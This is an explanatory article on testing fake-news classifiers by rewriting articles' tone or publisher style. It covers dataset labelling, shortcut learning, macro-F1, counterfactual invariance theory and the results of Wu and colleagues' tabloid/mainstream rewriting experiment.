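# Testing misinformation classifiers by changing one attribute of real and fake articles

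## What misinformation detectors learn from, and how an altered test set is made

A misinformation detector is a text classifier, a program that labels news articles or short claims as real or fake. Researchers train detectors on labeled articles, then score them on articles left out of the training. Many detectors score well, but a high score doesn't show how the detector tells real from fake. False stories often differ from true ones in wording that has no bearing on whether the events happened, and a detector could rely on those differences.

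An altered test set measures how much that wording matters. The test designer changes one attribute of each test article, such as its emotional tone or its publisher's house style, but keeps its real or fake label. The same detector then classifies the articles again. If its score falls, the detector was relying on that attribute or on something else the rewriting changed.

### How a text-only detector works

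*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) defines the task as predicting the labels of unlabeled articles from their text alone, given a collection in which some articles are labeled. The detector gets no reader comments, no record of who shared the story and no other reporting of the same event.

One way to build such a detector is to fine-tune a language model such as RoBERTa, which has already been trained on a large body of general text. The model turns an article into a list of numbers, and a small added layer turns that list into two scores, one for real and one for fake. A training algorithm then adjusts both the model and the layer to reduce the loss, a number that grows when the detector gives the recorded label a low probability. The loss doesn't measure whether an article's claims match events in the world, so any pattern that separates the real articles from the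 fake ones can reduce it, whether that pattern is a habit of phrasing or a false statement.

The other way is to ask a general-purpose language model without training it for the task. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, gave articles to models such as Llama 3.1 and asked for a one-word answer, "fake" or "real". A large model of this kind does have some knowledge of the world, up to the date when its training data ends.

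In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can fact-check from stored knowledge alone. They asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, on its six-point scale. Standard models using only stored knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. With summaries of relevant fact-checks in the prompt, the best model scored 0.90, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so this score mostly shows that a model can find and repeat an answer it was given. The lower scores are the relevant ones for text-only detection, and they come from models available in early 2025.

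Without a search engine, any detector would fail on some inputs. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had eight experts review 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. Every expert found at least half of the claims impossible to judge validly without looking something up. The paper's example of a claim that can't be judged is one about what "the senator" said, with no senator named. Longer texts were easier to judge because they contain more context. Thibault and colleagues warn that comparing detectors on such data may only identify the one that best learns shortcuts. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), covers newer systems that try to avoid this problem, including detectors that retrieve evidence and agents that split a claim into parts and search for each. The detectors that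 Wu and colleagues and Tahmasebi and colleagues tested did not search for evidence.

### Three datasets and the origin of their labels

Both teams used the same three datasets. Two of the datasets, PolitiFact and GossipCop, come from *FakeNewsNet*, a repository that Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) assembled from fact-checking websites.

For the PolitiFact dataset, Shu and colleagues used the verdicts that the site's journalists and outside experts had reached on political stories. They then fetched each original article from its web address, from an archive or through a Google search. GossipCop was a site that rated celebrity stories from 0 to 10, and they labeled every story rated under 5 as fake. Almost 90% of the site's stories scored below 5, which left few real ones, so they collected articles from the entertainment site E! Online and labeled all of them as real. The labels of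 these articles therefore rest on E! Online's reputation, and the articles share its house style.

Fetching articles by search also introduced errors. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) found that an article on celebrities' reactions to an attack in New York was labeled unreliable, although it paired each reaction with its source tweet.

*Truth of Varying Shades*, by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, introduced the third dataset, Labeled Unreliable News (LUN). Its articles are labelled solely by publisher. Real articles come from Gigaword, a corpus of news-agency and newspaper text. Fake ones come from seven websites of three types. Satire sites, such as The Onion, imitate news but signal that they are joking. Hoax sites try to make readers believe a paranoid story. Propaganda sites mislead readers in favour of a political or social agenda.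 An accurate report on a propaganda site therefore counts as fake, as does a joke whose author never meant to deceive anyone.

Wu and colleagues cut each dataset down to equal numbers of real and fake articles. In LUN, which has three types of fake article, they took equal numbers of each type. Tahmasebi and colleagues used the same selection.

| Dataset | Articles | Of which for testing | Why an article counts as real | Why an article counts as fake |
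|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 450 | 90 | Fact-checkers' verdict | Fact-checkers' verdict |
| GossipCop | 7,916 | 1,584 | E! Online published it | GossipCop rated it under 5 |
| LUN | 7,500 | 1,500 | It comes from Gigaword | One of seven unreliable sites published it |

In PolitiFact and GossipCop, the test articles are the most recent fifth, which imitates using a detector on news published after its training. In LUN, they are a random fifth. Wu and colleagues also write that no LUN publisher appears in both the training and the test articles. That was true of Rashkin and colleagues' original split, but it seems inconsistent with a random one. If publishers do overlap, a detector can score well by recognising publishers from its training articles.

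### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. One possible shortcut for a misinformation detector is to label emotional articles as fake.

Such a rule works because the two classes read differently. Rashkin and colleagues found that swear words were seven times as frequent in their unreliable articles as in their trusted ones. Second-person words such as "you" were 6.7 times as frequent and strongly subjective words 1.5 times, while numbers appeared less than half as often. The researchers suggest that editors at trusted outlets are stricter about removing personal language. This difference in editing does not show whether a story is true, since a news agency can report a false rumour in flat prose and an angry blogger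 can describe a real flood. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Truth over Tricks* that positive or negative emotion does not determine whether content is true, and that genuine social media posts are often written in a subjective style to attract attention.

Psychology offers some support for treating style as evidence. Wu and colleagues cite the Undeutsch hypothesis that genuine and invented statements differ in their language, but this hypothesis is about human liars. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, showed that language models write in a consistent style whatever the purpose of the text. Style can therefore help to tell who or what wrote an article and still fail to separate honest uses of a model from dishonest ones.

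Several experiments indicate how much shortcuts can contribute to a benchmark score. Zhou and colleagues trained a very simple model, which ignores word order and only weighs which words occur, on FakeNewsNet headlines. It reached about 78% accuracy, while BERT, a much larger model given the full article as well as the headline, reached 81%. About three quarters of the repository's articles are real, which inflates both accuracies, so the small gap between them is more informative than either figure. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" in the simple model included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". On another collection, NELA, the same team compared a random split of articles with one that put all of a news site's articles in either training or testing. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 97% on the random split to an average of 80% on the split by site, with wide variation between runs.

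Removing the telltale words does not solve the problem. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, studied a popular corpus whose real articles all come from Reuters. With duplicates, topic labels and the agency's name removed, a simple classifier still had an F1 score (defined below) of 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 words with the greatest weight lowered the score only to 0.93. When Verma applied classifiers trained on this corpus to LIAR, a collection of short political claims, they ranked fake above real barely better than chance. Some of that failure may come from the change from articles to single sentences. The deletion result is more useful to a test designer because, if a publisher's style runs through the whole text, changing it requires rewriting the whole text.

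### How to build an altered test set

One way to vary an attribute is to select among existing articles. Wan and colleagues do this for part of their work, choosing articles so that, say, fake ones are mostly negative in training and mostly positive in testing. This has the advantage of leaving the texts unchanged, but the training and test articles then differ in subject matter too. Rewriting makes it possible to compare each article with its own altered version. The process has six steps.

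1. **Choose the attribute.** It should be a property that ought not to decide the label. Wu and colleagues chose publisher style, Tahmasebi and colleagues chose sentiment (whether the text is positive, negative or neutral).
2. **Choose reversal or neutralisation.** In a reversed set, real articles get the value thought typical of fake ones and fake articles get the value thought typical of real ones. Wu and colleagues gave real articles the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and fake articles the style of CNN. In a neutralised set every article gets the same neutral value.
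3. **Rewrite.** A language model, the rewriter, produces the new versions. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with a one-line request to rewrite the article in the style of a named publisher. Tahmasebi and colleagues' prompt also forbids the rewriter to change facts, to summarise or to expand.
4. **Check.** Somebody has to confirm that the attribute changed and look for off-target changes, meaning any other difference that the rewriting introduced, such as a new length or an altered fact.
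5. **Keep the labels.** Each new version inherits the label of its original. This rests on an assumption, label preservation: a true article must still be true after the rewriting, and a false one still false.
6. **Score the same detector on both sets.** There is no retraining in between. The drop is the original score minus the altered score, in percentage points.

An invented pair of news items shows what steps 2 and 3 produce. In the imaginary town of Millhaven, the library reopened on Monday and the council has no plans for the swimming pool. Suppose real news in the training data tends to be cheerful and fake news gloomy.

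| Version | Library item (real) | Pool item (fake) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Good news for Millhaven: the town library reopened on Monday after six weeks of roof repairs, which cost £40,000. | A bitter loss for Millhaven: the council will shut the town pool on Friday and turn it into a car park. |
| Reversed | A sorry business for Millhaven: the town library reopened on Monday after six weeks of roof repairs, which cost £40,000. | A treat for Millhaven: the council will shut the town pool on Friday and turn it into a car park. |
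| Neutralised | The town library in Millhaven reopened on Monday after six weeks of roof repairs, which cost £40,000. | The council in Millhaven will shut the town pool on Friday and turn it into a car park. |

A detector that relies only on tone labels both originals correctly and both reversed items wrongly. It gives the two neutralised items the same label, so it gets one of them right. A detector with access to the council's minutes and the library's opening hours would get all six right. Reversal is thus the harsher test, but unlike neutralisation, it depends on the designer's guess about which tone goes with which label. If the guess is wrong, the "reversed" set makes the shortcut work better than before.

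The neutralised pair also shows how little information a text-only detector has. Nothing in the two sentences marks the second as false, and a human reader from another town could not tell that it was false either.

### Precision, recall and macro-F1

A detector that favours one label can still have high accuracy, which is the share of articles it labels correctly. The usual alternative is macro-F1. The counts below were used to calculate one of Tahmasebi and colleagues' scores, for Llama 3.1 on the neutralised versions of the 90 PolitiFact test articles.

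| | Detector's label: real | Detector's label: fake |
|---|---|---|
| 45 real articles | 40 | 5 |
| 45 fake articles | 29 | 16 |

Precision for the fake class is the share of the detector's "fake" labels that are correct: 16 of 21, or 76.2%. Recall is the share of fake articles that it caught: 16 of 45, or 35.6%. F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays low if either part is low. For the fake class it is 48.5%. For the real class, precision is 40 of 69 and recall 40 of 45, which gives an F1 of 70.2%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two class scores, 59.3%, while accuracy is 62.2%. The difference grows as a detector becomes more one-sided. One that answered "real" every time would have an accuracy of 50% on these articles and a macro-F1 of 33.3%.

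### When the label should stay and when it should change

Researchers were testing language systems by editing their input before the altered versions of these datasets were made. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method based on software testing that popularized a distinction between two kinds of edit. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the prediction. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not change a program's estimate of the customer's satisfaction. In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the estimate more positive.

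Altered test sets belong to the first kind. They differ from CheckList's own invariance tests in how they are scored. CheckList counts every prediction that changes, which requires no correct labels, whereas a drop in accuracy is the difference between two totals. If ten articles go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty predictions changed.

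The second kind requires a truth-changing edit, which makes a true text false (or the reverse) with almost no change to its style. In the Millhaven library item, replacing "reopened" with "stayed shut" changes the correct label from real to fake. A detector that labels everything "real" gives the same prediction however the tone changes, so only a truth-changing edit can reveal this flaw.

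## When a prediction should stay the same: the assumptions behind the test

Testing a classifier on altered articles counts a changed prediction as an error. This is fair only if the prediction should have stayed the same, an assumption that needs justification for real news. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) defined this requirement mathematically and worked out when meeting it improves a classifier's performance on new data.

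### The definition

A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z and z' of Z.

- X is the text, and f(X) is the prediction for it.
- Z is the attribute, such as tone. The small letters z and z' stand for two of its values, such as cheerful and gloomy.
- X(z) is the text that would have existed if the attribute had had the value z and everything else had stayed as it was.

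The equation must hold except in cases with probability zero. It does not include the correct label, Y, so invariance does not measure accuracy.

Nobody observes both X(z) and X(z') for a published article, because its author wrote it only once. The rewriter produces a substitute for the missing version.

### A detector that follows tone, in numbers

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 articles, half are real and half are fake. Of the 500 fake articles, 400 are sensational, and of the 500 real ones, 400 are calm, so tone matches the label in 80% of the set. Evidence in the content points to the correct label in 75% of articles. Within each label, this evidence is equally reliable for sensational and calm articles.

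| | Content evidence right | Content evidence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tone matches the label | 600 | 200 |
| Tone does not match the label | 150 | 50 |

The best rule always follows tone, because tone and content either agree or, where they disagree, tone is right in 200 articles and content in 150. This rule is 80% accurate, and the content evidence adds nothing to its accuracy.

| Test set | Best rule on the original articles | Content-only rule |
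|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 75% |
| Tone independent of the label | 50% | 75% |
| Reversed (all fake articles calm, all real ones sensational) | 0% | 75% |
| Neutralised (all articles calm) | 50% | 75% |

A developer who looked only at the original test set would choose the tone rule. That choice would be right as long as tone matched the label in more than 75% of articles, but a drop of just over five percentage points in that share would make it wrong.

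Accuracy can also hide a dependence on tone. Suppose the content evidence were right in 85% of articles. The best rule would then follow content whenever content and tone disagreed, so its labels would not change with tone and its accuracy would be 85% on all four test sets. But for a fake article with correct content evidence, the probability of "fake" would still fall from 96% in a sensational version to 59% in a calm one.

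### Why reversal and neutralisation are different tests

In the reversed set, tone completely determines the label, so the rule "sensational means real, calm means fake" scores 100% without using any content. In the neutralised set, tone has a single value, so no rule based on tone alone can beat 50%. The label of a balanced set has one bit of information. Tone provides 0.28 of that bit in the original articles, all of it in the reversed set and none in the neutralised set.

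A low score on a reversed set is evidence that a detector trained on ordinary articles relies on tone. A high score means little if the developers trained or tuned the detector on reversed articles, because it could have learned the opposite shortcut and treat a calm tone as a sign of fake news. Neutralisation prevents this if the rewriter gives both classes the same tone. If the rewritten fake articles remain slightly more excited than the real ones, a detector can still use tone to help tell them apart.

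The 0% in the table also depends on the designer guessing the detector's rule correctly. Tahmasebi and colleagues made real articles negative and fake ones positive, then found that the detector they examined most closely tended to treat neutral articles as real and both positive and negative ones as fake. A detector that followed this rule strictly would label their whole reversed set "fake" and score 50%.

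### How the text and the label came about

Whether invariance is worth having depends on how a dataset's articles and labels arose. Veitch and colleagues describe this with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. They split the text into three parts, here called C, W and M, according to how each relates to the attribute and the label.

| Part of the text | Does the attribute affect it? | Does it have a causal link with the label? | Possible example |
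|---|---|---|---|
| C | No | Possibly | The claim that the pool will shut on Friday |
| W | Possibly | No | The words "a bitter loss" |
| M | Yes | Yes | An angry writer's exaggeration that every pool in the county will shut |

The split into these parts is a tool for proofs, so the parts don't have to be identifiable in a real article. The key step is that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on C.

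In the *causal* graph, the text affects the label. Veitch and colleagues' example is the number of "helpful" votes on a product review, because shoppers read the review before they vote. If the attribute is sentiment, M might be the extra detail that an enthusiastic reviewer adds, which makes the review more helpful. In the *anti-causal* graph, the label affects the text. Someone who thinks a film deserves four stars writes a review to explain why. The attribute might then be the film's genre, and the predicted star rating should not change when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant".

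Both graphs allow the attribute and label to be associated without either causing the other. One source of such an association is confounding, where the two share a cause. For example, book buyers may write more cheerful reviews than clothes buyers and also give more helpful votes. The other source is selection, where an item's chance of entering the dataset depends on both attribute and label. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then horror will be associated with high ratings in the dataset.

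Veitch and colleagues call an association *purely spurious* if Y ⊥ X | C, Z, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given". Someone who knows C and the attribute Z learns nothing more about the label Y from the rest of the text, including M.

### The pattern that an invariant detector must show

Ordinary data contain each article in only one tone, but Theorem 3.2 gives a pattern that every invariant predictor must show in such data. The pattern depends on the graph.

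- In the anti-causal graph, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Among articles with the same label, predictions have the same distribution whatever the attribute.
- In the causal graph with confounding but no selection, f(X) ⊥ Z. Predictions have the same distribution whatever the attribute, with all labels pooled.
- In the causal graph with selection but no confounding, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y again, provided that the association is purely spurious.

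Suppose the 1,000 articles came from the anti-causal graph. The content-only rule labels 75% of fake articles and 25% of real ones "fake" in either tone, so it fits the first pattern but not the second. Because 400 of the 500 sensational articles are fake, the rule labels 325 of the 500 "fake", or 65%, compared with 35% of the calm ones. A developer who chose the second pattern and forced those two shares to be equal would damage a detector that was already invariant to tone.

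Showing the right pattern doesn't prove invariance either, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that for a predictor with two possible answers, no set of such independence conditions limits how often its answer would change. In a version of their simplest example, a detector labels 50 of 100 calm articles "fake" and 50 of 100 sensational ones. Changing the tone might change none of the predictions or all 200. The counts are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires running the detector on the same article in two tones. This is the best theoretical argument for rewriting articles instead of comparing existing ones.

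Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the attribute does not causally affect. If the attribute affects every variable, the predictor must always give the same answer. A publisher decides which stories to run, which facts to include and how to phrase them, so it may influence almost everything in an article. There may be exceptions, but the result is a reason to prefer narrow attributes, such as the tone of the wording, over broad ones, such as the publisher.

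### When ignoring the attribute pays off

Theorem 4.2 concerns classifiers trained in one setting and used in another. Veitch and colleagues call two settings *causally compatible* if they have the same causal graph and the same proportion of each label, and differ only in confounding or selection. For example, sensational articles might be mostly fake in one setting and mostly real in the other.

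Write P for the training data, Q for the new setting and L for the loss, which can be squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers). Let f* be the predictor with the lowest average loss on P among all the invariant ones. The theorem is that f* also has the lowest average loss on Q among all the invariant ones:

f* = argmin E_P[L(Y, f(X))] = argmin E_Q[L(Y, f(X))], with f invariant.

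Here E is the average over a setting, and argmin gives the predictor that minimizes that average. The result holds in the anti-causal graph. In the causal graph, it holds if the association is purely spurious and there is no confounding. With confounding, it still holds if the association is purely spurious, there is no selection, and C and the confounder have additive effects on the label.

A developer can therefore find the best invariant detector for the new setting without any data from it. But the theorem covers only comparisons among invariant detectors. In the numerical example, the tone rule would still beat the content rule in a new setting where tone matched the label 78% of the time.

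Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about data pooled from several sources in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. In one of their examples, a hospital first contributes notes chosen as likely to mention drug abuse, and later contributes ordinary notes. An invariant predictor's expected loss stays constant through such a change if the overall proportion of each label also stays constant. The content rule's steady 75% is an instance of this.

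Theorem 4.4 takes up the stronger hope that an invariant detector is the safest choice of all, meaning that its loss in the worst compatible setting is lower than any other detector's:

f_minimax = argmin over all f of max over all compatible Q of E_Q[L(Y, f(X))].

In general, f* is not this predictor. The two are the same if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and there is overlap, meaning that every value of the attribute occurs with more than one label.

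Veitch and colleagues' counterexample shows that invariance can make a detector worse when the association isn't purely spurious. In news terms, imagine that the only useful signal is a stock phrase that appears in every article that is both fake and sensational, and in no others. A calm version of such an article is still fake but lacks the phrase, so an invariant detector must ignore the phrase and make the same guess for every article. A detector that labels an article fake when it contains the phrase does better in every setting. The phrase belongs to M, which invariance discards even when it would be useful everywhere.

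### Experiments on Amazon reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested these ideas by training BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They used the usual loss plus a regulariser that penalises predictions that break one of the two patterns. The marginal regulariser compares all predictions for one value of the attribute with all predictions for the other. The conditional regulariser makes the same comparison within each label.

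The first experiment used an artificial attribute, one of two meaningless endings added to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in some reviews. By design, the ending was correlated with the review's score. Swapping the endings produced exact counterfactual pairs. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the graph is anti-causal and the conditional regulariser is the right one. With it, swapping the endings changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels. The best result with the marginal regulariser was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties also made the model much less accurate on ordinary reviews.

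A more natural test used sentiment as the attribute, which the researchers inferred from the star rating. In the causal version of the task, BERT predicted whether readers had found a review helpful. In the anti-causal version, it predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing". The researchers then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The regulariser that matched the graph made predictions less sensitive to the swap. Applying the marginal regulariser to the anti-causal data made them *more* sensitive than using no regulariser.

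The team also varied the association between sentiment and label. In training, the two agreed in 30% of reviews. As that share rose in the test data, the accuracy of the ordinary models fell steeply, and in the causal task it was worse than chance when the share reached 80%. Models with the matching regulariser held up better, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set because they could no longer use the shortcut.

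These results support the theory, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew the graph because they had created the associations themselves, by choosing which reviews to include or where to set the threshold for "helpful". Swapping adjectives from a list is also a much cruder way to change sentiment than rewriting an article.

### Which graph fits misinformation?

Whether a prediction should stay the same depends on who or what decides the label, which differs across the three datasets used by Wu et al. and Tahmasebi et al.

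Labeling articles as real or fake looks like a causal task under the definition in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), because the text comes first and a fact-checker then labels it. But the fact-checker's verdict also depends on events outside the text.

Selection is almost certain here because PolitiFact does not check every claim. Its journalists ask, among other things, whether a statement may leave a misleading impression and whether a typical person would wonder if it was true. Such choices could skew the data either way. If a calm claim gets checked only when someone already suspects it is false, then the calm claims that get checked will be false unusually often. Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern in FakeNewsNet, where most unreliable articles had click-bait titles that mentioned celebrities, and they attributed it to how fact-checking sites choose stories.

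Confounding is likely as well. Celebrity gossip, for instance, may be both more excitable and more often false than other news. *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention* (2025) includes a causal graph for social media in which confounders affect both an item's content and its label. With confounding and selection both present, the causal graph fits neither pattern in Theorem 3.2, so a developer has no sound basis for choosing a regulariser. Anthis and Veitch (2023) add a third possibility in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. If selection depends on the input, such as how a claim reads, the condition that matches invariance is calibration, meaning that among items with the same score, the proportion of each label should not vary with the attribute.

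**In the anti-causal graph, an intention to deceive shapes the text.** *The Language of Fake News* (Grieve and Woodfield, 2023) defines fake news as news intended to deceive, so an honest mistake is not fake news. *Veracity and register in fake news analysis* (Baissa, Fuoli and Grieve, 2025) argues that fact-checkers' labels in existing datasets are best read as a proxy for the author's intent, because only intent can explain systematic differences in language between real and fake news.

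The theorems give their strongest guarantees in the anti-causal graph, but Veitch and colleagues assume there that the link between attribute and label is non-causal. If a deceiver picks a sensational tone in order to deceive, the label directly causes the attribute, and there is less reason to expect their association to vary between settings.

**The publisher determines the label.** This is the rule for all of LUN and for the real half of GossipCop. The text does not cause the label and the label does not cause the text, since both follow from the publisher. Tan and colleagues use this graph, X ← Z → Y, and break a shortcut prediction down into two steps:

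P(Y | W) = Σ P(Y | Z) × P(Z | W), summed over the possible sources Z.

The detector uses the wording W to estimate who published the article, then calculates the probability of "fake" from the share of each publisher's articles that are fake. It doesn't consider what the article claims. Every article from *The Onion* counts as fake and none from the newspapers in Gigaword do, so if the wording makes it 90% likely that an article came from *The Onion* and 10% likely that it came from a Gigaword newspaper, the probability of "fake" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 90%.

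If the attribute is the publisher, LUN violates the theory's conditions. Each publisher has only one label, so there is no overlap. Literally changing the publisher could also change the label, because under LUN's rule an *Onion* story published in a Gigaword newspaper would count as real. A test designer has to say that only the style changes and that the label now stands for a more fundamental property than the publisher's name, although LUN has no measurement of that property.

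GossipCop mixes this kind of label with fact-checkers' verdicts. To avoid undocumented mixtures like this, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) that dataset builders record the causal direction of each item or collect data in one direction only.

Uncertainty about the causal graph is less of a problem for an altered test set than for a regulariser. Anyone can run a detector on two versions of an article and compare its predictions without knowing how the label arose. The graph matters when someone infers from unchanged predictions that the detector will do better elsewhere.

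### Is a sensational tone legitimate evidence?

A critic could say that the test penalizes detectors for sensibly using tone as evidence, as careful readers do. Wu and colleagues themselves write that reputable outlets keep a balanced tone while unreliable ones often resort to sensationalism.

The best evidence on the critic's side is Grieve and Woodfield's study of Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who fabricated many stories. An inquiry by the newspaper had identified the fake stories, so the two linguists could compare real and fake articles by the same writer. The real ones were denser in information and written with more conviction. House style cannot explain that difference. But the study covers only one reporter, and the difference it found is not in sensationalism. Information density would also be a poor attribute to change in a test set, because a rewriter could hardly raise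 it without adding facts.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a feature predicts the label across a collection from whether changing that feature alters the correct label. The objection treats these as one question. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in a given sentence doesn't change the sentence's sentiment. Tone can work the same way. It may predict falsehood across many articles, even though a calmer account of the Millhaven pool closure is no truer than a bitter one.

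Such correlations last only as long as the habits behind them, and people who write fake news can change their habits on purpose. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model can imitate a trusted outlet quickly and cheaply. *Authentic Language in Fake News*, a Social Science Research Council essay on detecting fake news by its style, similarly concedes that linguistic clues can narrow down the field of suspect articles but don't help with fakes that follow the conventions of news writing.

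The objection has more force when "fake" means misleading. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish irrelevant features from necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, but the word "not" is necessary in many sentences because removing it changes the right answer, even though the word can't settle the answer alone. Changing a feature and expecting the same prediction is a valid test only if the feature is irrelevant. An article that reports a routine pool closure in the language of a cover-up can mislead even if every fact in it is correct. If rewriting it in a neutral tone would stop it from misleading, tone is a necessary feature, and a detector should change its prediction after the rewrite.

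Researchers can disagree about which features a classifier should ignore. Veitch and colleagues treated negation words as an attribute to ignore in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which such words often accompany the label "contradiction". Their conditional regulariser greatly improved accuracy on the groups of examples where the models did worst. Joshi and colleagues, however, use negation in the same dataset as a prime example of a necessary feature. Eisenstein argues that any definition of "spurious" requires this kind of judgement about the task.

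So the critic is right when articles closely resemble the detector's training data and their writers aren't trying to evade it. Tone may be a useful signal in that case. When writers can adapt, the same detector is vulnerable, and the drop in its performance on an altered test set measures how vulnerable it is.

### What has to be true for a drop to mean something

Reading a drop as a sign of dependence on a shortcut requires four assumptions.

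1. *The rewriter can change the attribute alone.* If it also shortens the article or smooths its grammar, the drop may come from those changes. Joshi and colleagues give an example of how much the construction of a test can matter. They tested whether RoBERTa-large wrongly concludes that one sentence follows from another because the two share most of their words. On the cases where it did not follow, accuracy was 56.2% in a specially built test set and 93.6% in similar examples from MNLI. The built set contained grammatical constructions that were rare in training, so the shared words were not the only difficulty.

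2. *The label survives the rewriting.* A rewriter that drops "not" or alters a quotation can make a true article false. The detector may then be right and the inherited label wrong. Tahmasebi and colleagues did find altered quotations when they forced articles into a negative tone.

3. *The attribute is irrelevant to the label.* Even a flawless rewriting fails this condition if the label covers misleading presentation. A human check that every fact is still there would not reveal the problem, because it lies in what the label means.

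4. *The altered text could plausibly occur.* The two halves of a reversed set differ here. A fake story in the style of CNN is just what a deceiver would want to produce. A CNN report in the style of the *National Enquirer* has no such obvious author, although genuine news does reach people through excited social media posts. A detector that fails mainly on the real half may therefore have a less urgent problem than its total score suggests, and a designer can find this out by reporting the two halves separately.

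## Experiments that rewrite articles in another publisher's style

The two halves of a reversed set come from different requests to the rewriter. Wu and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test with an experiment first released in 2023, in which each request was a single line naming a publisher. They used it to show the need for SheepDog, a detector they had trained on articles rewritten in several tones. Other researchers have since reused the experiment's test articles.

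### Four test sets from two tabloids and two mainstream outlets

Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*, a British tabloid, and fake ones in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*. They chose these publishers for their popularity and used every combination.

| | Fake articles in the style of CNN | Fake articles in the style of *The New York Times* |
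|---|---|---|
| Real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* | Set A | Set B |
| Real articles in the style of *The Sun* | Set C | Set D |

Sets A and B therefore differ only in their fake articles, and sets A and C only in their real ones. (Tahmasebi and colleagues describe A and B as the two tabloid styles and C and D as the two mainstream ones, which is a mistake.)

The prompt doesn't tell GPT-3.5 to keep the facts. Wu and colleagues checked whether rewriting preserved the main claims, but they checked articles rewritten in an "objective" tone, not the ones rewritten in publishers' styles.

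### How 13 detectors scored

The detectors fall into three groups:

- Four are purpose-built fake news detectors. One of them, DualEmo, adds measures of emotion to BERT.
- Six are language models fine-tuned on the labeled articles, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Another, UDA, is a BERT model trained to give the same answer when an article has been translated into another language and back.
- Three are general-purpose models with no training for the task: GPT-3.5, InstructGPT and LLaMA2-13B.

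The scores for the first two groups are averages over ten runs, while each general-purpose model ran once. The table gives macro-F1 on the original articles and on set A for two detectors from each group.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (purpose-built) | 79.85 → 71.11 | 70.64 → 67.71 | 79.46 → 66.34 |
| DualEmo (purpose-built) | 87.76 → 72.42 | 75.36 → 69.47 | 81.52 → 56.55 |
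| BERT (fine-tuned) | 84.99 → 72.31 | 74.50 → 68.98 | 80.96 → 56.35 |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.40 → 76.17 | 74.05 → 71.00 | 82.12 → 52.47 |
| GPT-3.5 (untrained) | 69.61 → 42.13 | 56.30 → 39.59 | 79.97 → 59.63 |
| LLaMA2-13B (untrained) | 63.15 → 33.24 | 53.54 → 25.79 | 70.97 → 32.64 |

All 13 detectors did worse on set A of every dataset. The ten trained detectors lost 9 to 15 points on PolitiFact but only 3 to 6 on GossipCop. The drops on GossipCop may be smaller because its real articles come from a celebrity news site, so its real and fake articles may not have differed much in how tabloid-like they were.

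The study's best-known figure, a decline of "up to 38%", is LLaMA2-13B's drop of 38.33 percentage points on LUN, which is 54% of its original score. LLaMA2-13B was one of the weakest detectors in the study. Among the trained detectors, the largest drop was 31.83 points.

LLaMA2-13B had a macro-F1 below 33.3 on set A of all three datasets, which is lower than a detector would score by giving every article the same label. This is possible only if it misclassified more than half of the articles, which suggests that its predictions still depended on style and that it had not merely lost a useful cue.

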